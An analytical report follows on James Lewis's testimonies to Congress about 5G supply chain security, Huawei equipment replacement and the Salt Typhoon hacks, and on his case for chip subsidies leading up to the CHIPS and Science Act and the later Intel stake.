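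The Western suppliers depended on China too. Lewis told Grassley that Nokia and Ericsson developed and made 5G equipment through joint ventures there, some with companies linked to the government. Senator Cory Gardner asked Ericsson's Jason Boswell whether Chinese research went into Ericsson's core products. Boswell said he would have to check, but that the company scanned, signed and distributed all its software from Sweden. Buying from Ericsson therefore gives a Swedish company control of software updates, but does not remove China from the supply chain.

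Lewis told Grassley and Senator Chris Coons in written answers that American and "like-minded" companies held ten times as many 5G patents as their Chinese competitors. That claim is hard to accept as it stands. Booker cited a study in his questions that put China's share of the patents essential to 5G standards at 34 per cent and the United States' share at 14 per cent. On those figures, every other country combined, including the United States, held about twice as many as China. Lewis may have been counting a different set of patents, but he did not say so.

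### His recommendations in 2019

Lewis gave the Judiciary Committee eight recommendations:

- Form closer intelligence, technology and security partnerships with countries that shared American concerns.
- Set strong security standards for telecoms equipment and supply chains.
- Use foreign aid to help developing countries avoid Chinese 5G equipment.
- Support research by Western equipment makers, including foreign ones.
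- Study how to communicate securely over networks that contain Huawei equipment.
- Adopt a federal strategy for telecoms supply chains, with complete or partial bans on Huawei.
- Direct research funding, tax, antitrust and intellectual property policy towards technological competitiveness.
- Plan for long-term engagement with China to bring its conduct into line with international norms.

The fifth recommendation shows that he expected bans to fail in some countries. He also admitted that subsidising foreign companies' research was politically sensitive.

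The committee's chairman, Lindsey Graham, went further than the officials who appeared before Lewis. He said there was "no way in hell" that Chinese technology should be acceptable, according to Next TV's *Chinese Telecoms Hit Hard in Judiciary 5G Hearing*. Strayer told him that putting China's 5G effort out of business was "not our goal". Christopher Krebs, head of the government's cybersecurity agency, worried that some allies had no affordable alternative, Government Technology reported. Graham also asked the administration to work with Congress on the new bills, according to The Hill's *Graham warns of 5G security threat from China*.

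Graham asked Lewis in a written question how to ensure trusted suppliers of the basic chip technology for 6G, the next generation. Lewis mostly repeated his testimony about American strength in components. He called for supporting research, education and patent protection, and for resisting foreign antitrust cases against American companies, but proposed nothing specific to 6G.

### The myths about a 5G race

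Lewis (2020), in *5G Supply Chain Security*, spent much of his March testimony arguing against alarm. People often said that 5G was a race the United States could not afford to lose. He was not sure what this meant, but "if there is a race, we are not losing." He rejected several common claims:

- China was ahead. By his count 57 Chinese cities had 5G and 50 American ones did, and what mattered was how much money companies made from it.
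- Huawei was the only supplier, or the best. He said Nokia and Ericsson made better and more secure equipment, and that a European intelligence agency had found Huawei's the easiest to exploit.
- Europe had rebuffed the United States. He said that Europeans agreed about the risk and differed over how to manage it.
- The government had allocated the wrong radio spectrum, the frequencies that carry wireless signals. Equipment suppliers told him that the process was working well enough.
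- China controlled the technical standards. He said Western companies still led 3GPP, the main standards body for 5G.

By February 2024 he was less confident about spectrum, listing 5G spectrum allocation among the fields where China was "clearly competitive" with the United States.

Some of his 2020 requests repeated those from 2019, but others were more specific. He wanted scholarships for science, engineering and language students, modelled on an Eisenhower-era program, and twice as much federal research money for 5G and cybersecurity. He said the Defense Department could sign joint research agreements with Nokia and Ericsson. He asked Congress to require new controls on exports of chip-making equipment, coordinated with Japan and Europe. He also wanted the Commerce Department to make clear that American companies could discuss standards in meetings that Huawei attended. The department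 did so that June. He said Washington should help allies that chose a partial ban to make it effective, and he advised against threatening to stop sharing intelligence with them. He wanted allies to commit to buying from several suppliers and to prefer those from democracies, even at a higher price.

Senators also sought Lewis's views on their own bills. John Thune was about to introduce one that would make network security a goal of trade negotiations, and Lewis called it long overdue. Dan Sullivan asked about Huawei's billion-dollar patent suit against Verizon. He feared that Huawei would use the court's disclosure process to obtain trade secrets, and he wanted to limit Chinese companies' access to that process. Lewis agreed that China used patent cases as a new route for espionage, and suggested considering sanctions.

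### The laws on replacing equipment and opening networks

Congress had already passed the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act when Lewis testified in March 2020, and the President signed it eight days later. The act bars carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on equipment that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) lists as a security threat. It also created a fund to help small carriers replace that equipment, in a program known as "rip and replace". Steven Berry, who represented smaller carriers, told senators that his members would have to build the new network before removing the old one, because rural customers needed service throughout, including for emergency calls. He estimated that a new network core alone would cost each carrier about $4 million.

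In 2020 the FCC estimated that the work would cost more than $1 billion, but the costs it later approved came to nearly $5 billion. Congress had provided $1.9 billion in December 2020. The $3 billion shortfall dominated the House hearing at which Lewis testified in February 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Addressing 'Rip and Replace' Shortfall Takes Center Stage at E&C Committee Hearing* (2024). In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2024), Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat and a cosponsor of the original bill, called vulnerable equipment still in American networks the clearest example of the danger.

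Lewis told the Senate that December that the replacement was 80 per cent complete "by most accounts", though he cited none. But Senator John Hickenlooper said at the hearing that thousands of towers still carried the equipment, and Tim Donovan, Berry's successor, said some carriers had been unable to patch or upgrade it, or buy spare parts, for five years. Later that month the annual defence authorisation act let the FCC borrow about $3 billion to cover the shortfall, to be repaid from a spectrum auction.

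A second law tried to create alternatives to Huawei. Traditional suppliers sell a carrier the radio access network as a package whose parts work only with one another. An open radio access network (Open RAN) uses standard connections, so a carrier can combine one company's radios with another's software. In 2020 Lewis expected this to favour the United States, which was strong in chips and software, but he had heard estimates that the change would take anywhere from three to ten years. Murphy told the same hearing that nobody had yet deployed fully compliant open equipment. He opposed a Senate bill that would have required rural carriers to plan a move to open networks in return for money to replace equipment.

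Congress chose instead to fund the development of open networks. The USA Telecommunications Act, proposed in the Senate in 2020 for this purpose, became part of the defence act that took effect in January 2021. The telecommunications measure had little effect until 2022, when Congress provided $1.5 billion over ten years. The Commerce Department made the first grants in 2023.

When Hickenlooper asked about Open RAN in December 2024, Lewis said that until that year every phone company he asked had called it unreliable and refused to use it. He said this had started to change. He hoped Open RAN would bring American companies back into the market, but warned that it would have the same security problems as the internet.

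### Chinese code in Western software

In November 2023 Lewis applied his argument about equipment to software, before a House Oversight subcommittee that was examining the programs federal agencies buy. Chinese apps were an obvious concern, but he was more troubled by Western software with Chinese components. Programmers often save time by inserting ready-made blocks of code called software development kits, some of which come from Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. An agency might buy an American travel app without knowing that part of it was Chinese. Lewis said that dozens of common applications contained Chinese software, but he again relied on an unpublished source, this time from industry.

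He proposed judging a product by whether anyone in China designs, connects, operates or manages it, who controls the data it collects, and what data it can reach. This test is more precise than going by the company's nationality, since he considered the risk low when a device or app had no connection to China.

Lewis recommended finding the hidden code with a "software bill of materials", which lists a program's components and their origins. He also wanted federal purchasing rules to cover the origin of software. He noted that the government could ban a risky app from official phones but not from employees' own phones.

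The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023) said members discussed how to protect federal software from hostile states. Nancy Mace, who chaired the subcommittee, and Gerald Connolly, its senior Democrat, also sent Lewis written questions. No law is known to have resulted from the hearing.

In February 2024 he also asked the House for a national privacy law and supported a study of home routers. The ROUTERS Act would require the Commerce Department to conduct one. The bill passed the full committee unanimously that March, according to the R Street Institute's *Groups Urge Support for the ROUTERS Act*, and later passed the House, according to the office of its sponsor, Robert E. Latta.

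The example Lewis gave for the study partly weakened his case. He cited a network of hijacked small-office routers that the Justice Department had just disrupted, but most were old models from two American brands, Cisco and Netgear. The hackers got in because the manufacturers had stopped issuing security updates.

### Salt Typhoon

At the December 2024 hearing, senators wanted to know how Chinese hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into American telephone companies. Lewis said the hackers had reportedly obtained the calls and text messages of important targets, and might have learned which Chinese agents the United States was watching. Banning Chinese suppliers could not have prevented the attack, because the largest American carriers had mostly avoided Huawei equipment. Lewis still thought the replacement program was important, but most of his new advice concerned penalties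 for China and better security at the carriers.

Ted Cruz asked how the next administration could deter Beijing. Lewis suggested regular talks, beginning with a warning that he expected China to ignore. He said the United States should then use its cyber forces to attack the systems that the hackers used, and offer to talk again.

Lewis also wanted the FCC to regulate carriers' security. He said major banks spent 6 to 12 per cent of their technology budgets on cybersecurity, while large telecoms companies spent 3 to 5 per cent. When the subcommittee's chairman, Ben Ray Luján, asked about the gap, Lewis said banks had more money and stricter regulators. Jerry Moran, the acting senior Republican, worried that hasty rules would leave small carriers with less to spend on security itself.

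The FCC was already planning to use a 1994 wiretapping law to require better protection, and Lewis thought this could help if the agency drafted the rules carefully. The FCC ruled in January 2025 that the law did require such protection, but withdrew the ruling in November under new leadership.

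## What industrial policy did he ask Congress to fund?

Lewis asked Congress to pay for research, technical education and chip factories. On 15 July 2021, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that keeping technology from China, the part that FIRRMA and ECRA had strengthened, was only half of a strategy. For the other half, he wanted Congress to fund the United States Innovation and Competition Act (USICA), which the Senate had passed in June by 68 votes to 32. The bill combined $52 billion for the chip industry with support for science and a Commerce Department program to find weak points in supply chains. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, called Lewis "unabashed" and summed up his message as "industrial policy, let's go", according to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Implementing Supply Chain Resiliency* (2023).

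### Living off Cold War science

Lewis had made a shorter version of this argument in his 2017 written statement to the Senate Banking Committee, where he described the United States as "coasting on the science investments of the Cold War". He argued that companies spent heavily on new products but very little on new ideas, so the government had to pay for basic research. He thought low research spending was one reason American productivity was growing slowly.

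He then wrote that China was allocating billions of dollars to fields such as chips, artificial intelligence and supercomputers while the United States allocated millions, "meaning we are being outspent a thousand to one". He seems to have based this ratio only on a billion being a thousand million. He cited no budgets, and he counted Chinese money for buying companies as well as for research. Public and private spending on research and development in 2017 was about $550 billion in the United States and just under $500 billion in China, adjusted for price differences. These totals cover every field, so China could have spent more in some of them, but a thousandfold gap isn't credible. By 2021 Lewis was saying only that China was "keeping pace" in some areas and outspending the United States "in some cases".

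In 2021 he also said the coasting began after the Cold War, when Congress spent more on the life sciences but trimmed funding for physics, mathematics and materials science. He conceded that American innovation had, if anything, increased afterwards, because companies were developing digital products. This weakens his complaint unless the harm from neglecting basic research takes decades to appear, which is roughly what he believed.

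As in 2020, Lewis drew on the Eisenhower years for his model for technical education, the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which gave students federal loans and fellowships. "Pay them and they will come," he told Senators Jacky Rosen and Raphael Warnock in written answers. He proposed paying full or partial tuition for degrees in subjects such as mathematics, physics and computing. He thought Congress might have to cap tuition, because colleges might respond by raising their fees.

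### The case for chip subsidies

The United States led in chip design and had about half the world market for chip-making equipment. Its weakness was fabrication, the manufacture of chips in plants known as fabs. Companies compare costs before deciding where to build a fab. Other governments compete for fabs with tax breaks, land and infrastructure, and Lewis wanted the U.S. government to compete too.

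Lewis said that a 2019 study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had found that only the United States, of the dozen or so countries with significant chip industries, did not use subsidies. The study, *Measuring distortions in international markets*, in fact found that all 21 companies it examined, including Intel, had benefited from research support and investment incentives. TechNode (2019) reported that Intel and Samsung received amounts similar to those of Chinese companies, though the money was a much smaller share of their revenue. China stood out for its use of cheap loans and government shareholdings. Lewis could fairly have said instead that Washington had no large program to attract chip factories.

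His figure for the decline in manufacturing is more accurate. He said that the American share of fabs had fallen by two-thirds, and told Senator Kyrsten Sinema that the country's share of chip production had gone from 35 to 10 per cent in two decades. In *Semiconductor Manufacturing Becomes Problem for Defense Industry, Senate Armed Services Committee Says*, the Coalition for Prosperous America, which lobbies for domestic producers, reports a fall from 40 per cent in the 1990s to about 13 per cent. The chip industry's usual estimate is 37 per cent in 1990 and 12 per cent in 2020, so the decline took three decades rather than two. American capacity grew over that time, but Asian capacity grew much faster.

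Lewis also said, without giving a source, that China had pledged more than $50 billion over five years from national funds and an equivalent amount from local governments. The national figure is close to the combined size of China's first two state chip funds, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. The local figure is harder to confirm because local funds don't always raise or spend what they announce.

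Lewis's strategic argument was that the United States depended on Taiwan for chips. Dario Gil, the head of research at IBM, told the same hearing that Taiwan and South Korea had all of the world's capacity to make chips below 10 nanometres, then the most advanced class. Lewis wanted their leading manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung, to build more in the United States. Senator Dan Sullivan said TSMC was strongly considering it. Lewis replied, "Contemplating and location are not the same." TSMC had already started building in Arizona, where it began volume production in late 2024.

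### Limits on the government's role

Lewis wanted federal money to reinforce the work of American companies because they spent far more on new technology than the government did. He did not want to copy China's state-directed economy, which he thought had wasted billions on inefficient or outdated chip plants.

Lewis's good example was SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chipmakers and the Defense Department set up in 1987 to compete with Japan. He concluded from it that officials should not direct the research or insist on particular technologies, and that companies should have "skin in the game", meaning their own money at risk. As a bad example he cited Solyndra, a solar-panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. The case had become the standard argument against backing a single company's technology.

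He also doubted that many agencies could invest like venture capital firms, which accept more risk and know their markets better. He made exceptions for In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests for the intelligence agencies, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. He wanted Congress to give both more money.

Officials who subsidize the construction of chip factories do not have to bet on an untested invention, but they still have to choose between applicants. Lewis acknowledged that someone had to decide which parts of the industry to support, and how, but he did not propose a method for deciding.

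Lewis wanted the Commerce Department to understand the market better. Cantwell asked what the department should do when small suppliers spotted new technology but had little influence over the companies they supplied. Lewis said the government should let the market work and look for places where it didn't. He told her in writing that officials should know an industry as well as a Wall Street analyst does, which meant visiting plants and spending a lot of time on the phone. He also wanted the department to revive its Technology Administration, a policy office abolished in 2007.

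### Selective decoupling

Lewis wanted to reduce China's role in the chip supply chain without dismantling the chain. He thought plants in friendly countries such as Ireland and Israel could stay where they were, but China should never become the only supplier of any component or process. He called this selective decoupling, which meant cutting ties with China where they created a security risk and keeping other trade. "We should in turn exploit the Chinese market as long as possible," he wrote, provided controls on technology were working.

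Senator Shelley Moore Capito had pointed out that China made most of the world's shipping containers. In his written answer, Lewis suggested asking how easily others could make a product if China cut off supply, whether price movements pointed to deliberate interference, and whether China's market share gave it the opportunity to interfere.

Selling to China is harder to judge because the same sale can help both sides. The Congressional Research Service notes that chip-related sales before 2018 earned revenue for American companies but also helped China develop competitive capabilities. Lewis's condition that controls must work was meant to prevent this, but he criticised those controls as outdated in the same testimony, so by his own account the condition was only partly met.

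Sullivan worried about American financiers investing in Chinese companies with military or Communist Party links. Lewis answered that some transactions were still safe, but that the "safe space is shrinking". In 2023, President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese advanced chips and certain kinds of AI. Trade in older chips, many materials and some research remained open in 2025, so American policy broadly resembled what Lewis had recommended. But Lewis had used security risk to decide what should be restricted, whereas the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

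A 2025 paper by three specialists, published by Lewis's own institute, CSIS, supported his view that controls were not enough. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues that controls set China back only briefly, cost American companies revenue they needed for research, and led Beijing to redouble its subsidies. Lewis would probably have disputed part of the last point, since he thought China had always intended to replace foreign suppliers.

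### Artificial intelligence

Lewis said little about AI in these testimonies. In 2017 he warned senators not to take "media hyperbole about a war over AI" too seriously. In 2021 he gave it one paragraph, writing that the technologies behind AI were not easy to control and that China had significant strength in the field. Research was spread across several countries, including Canada, Britain, Israel and Germany, and he wanted Washington to work with those that shared its distrust of China. When Senator John Thune asked how to stay ahead in 5G and AI, Lewis discussed technical standards, education and radio spectrum, but not AI.

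In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that roughly matched leading American ones, despite U.S. chip controls. DeepSeek's use of the H800, one of the chips Nvidia modified for China, supports Lewis's doubts about such controls.

### Cost, overcapacity and picking winners

Senator Rick Scott, noting that the national debt was almost $30 trillion, asked the witnesses what companies could do without more government borrowing. Lewis said companies could tell the government more clearly what would help, including on tax and monetary policy. This did not answer the question about debt. In his written statement, he called the spending a "down payment" that would more than repay its cost, but he gave no estimate of the return. He also said it was better to overspend and stay ahead of China than to underspend and fall behind.

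One economic argument for subsidising fabs is that manufacturers improve with practice, so an early investment can create a lasting lead. Preliminary estimates by the Yale economist Pinelopi Goldberg and her colleagues suggest that this effect is smaller than people commonly believe, and that much of the knowledge spreads to other countries. If so, American subsidies would partly help foreign producers. Lewis's security argument doesn't depend on such a lead, because an Arizona fab would be valuable during a blockade of Taiwan even if its chips were expensive. But the estimates make his promise of repayment harder to accept.

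Critics also feared that subsidies would produce too many chips. Lewis blamed the 2021 shortage mainly on carmakers, which had cancelled orders early in the pandemic and then found that chipmakers had switched to other products. He expected growing demand to absorb any new capacity. Worldwide chip sales fell by about 8 per cent in 2023 but rose by about 19 per cent in 2024, so he was broadly right about the industry as a whole. Individual plants can still lack customers, and Intel has postponed the opening of its first Ohio fab from 2025 to 2030 or later. Gary Gereffi, a supply chain researcher at Duke University, cited ventilators as a warning at the hearing. During the pandemic, the government's stock grew from 10,000 to more than 95,000 in about four months, but hospitals used very few of them.

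Senator Deb Fischer warned against a slow, "top down" bureaucracy. Gil replied that industry should lead the planned national chip research centre. Lewis drew a similar lesson from SEMATECH.

### From USICA to the CHIPS and Science Act

The House passed its own version of the bill in February 2022, but the two chambers could not agree on all of it. Congress then passed a narrower law, the CHIPS and Science Act, which Biden signed on 9 August 2022. It provided about $52.7 billion for chips, including $39 billion to encourage manufacturing, and created a 25 per cent tax credit for investment in chip plants. The law made selective decoupling a condition of the subsidies. Companies that took the money had to agree not to expand advanced chip production in China for ten years, though they could keep making some older chips there.

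Congress left out the supply chain program that Lewis had supported. It also dropped USICA's trade provisions, which the Coalition for Prosperous America had criticised in *Senate Hearing on Supply Chain Resilience Forgets Recent 'China Bill' Could Weaken It* as an obstacle to moving supply chains out of China.

The act authorised large increases for the science agencies, but Congress had to appropriate the money each year and mostly did not. For 2024 it authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but provided about $9 billion. Lewis had asked for full funding, and he thought basic research was the part of his plan that companies were least likely to pay for.

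The Commerce Department announced its largest manufacturing awards in 2024, including $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC and $4.7 billion for Samsung. The companies had to put up most of the investment and would receive the grants as they met agreed milestones. Both conditions fit Lewis's rule that private money should be at risk.

### The stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration changed the terms for Intel, taking about 10 per cent of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants the government had awarded but not yet paid. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the deal did not put officials in charge of research. But the deal tied public money to the fortunes of one company, the danger Lewis had illustrated with Solyndra. It also gave the government a financial interest in a competitor of TSMC and Samsung, which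 the government was subsidising under the same law. The deal released Intel from most of the milestones, so the public had less assurance that the company would build what it had promised.

The administration moved further from Lewis's advice that December, when the Commerce Department announced a preliminary agreement to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up developing lasers for chip-making, in return for shares. This was very close to venture capital, and Commerce was not one of the agencies Lewis had thought could make that kind of investment.
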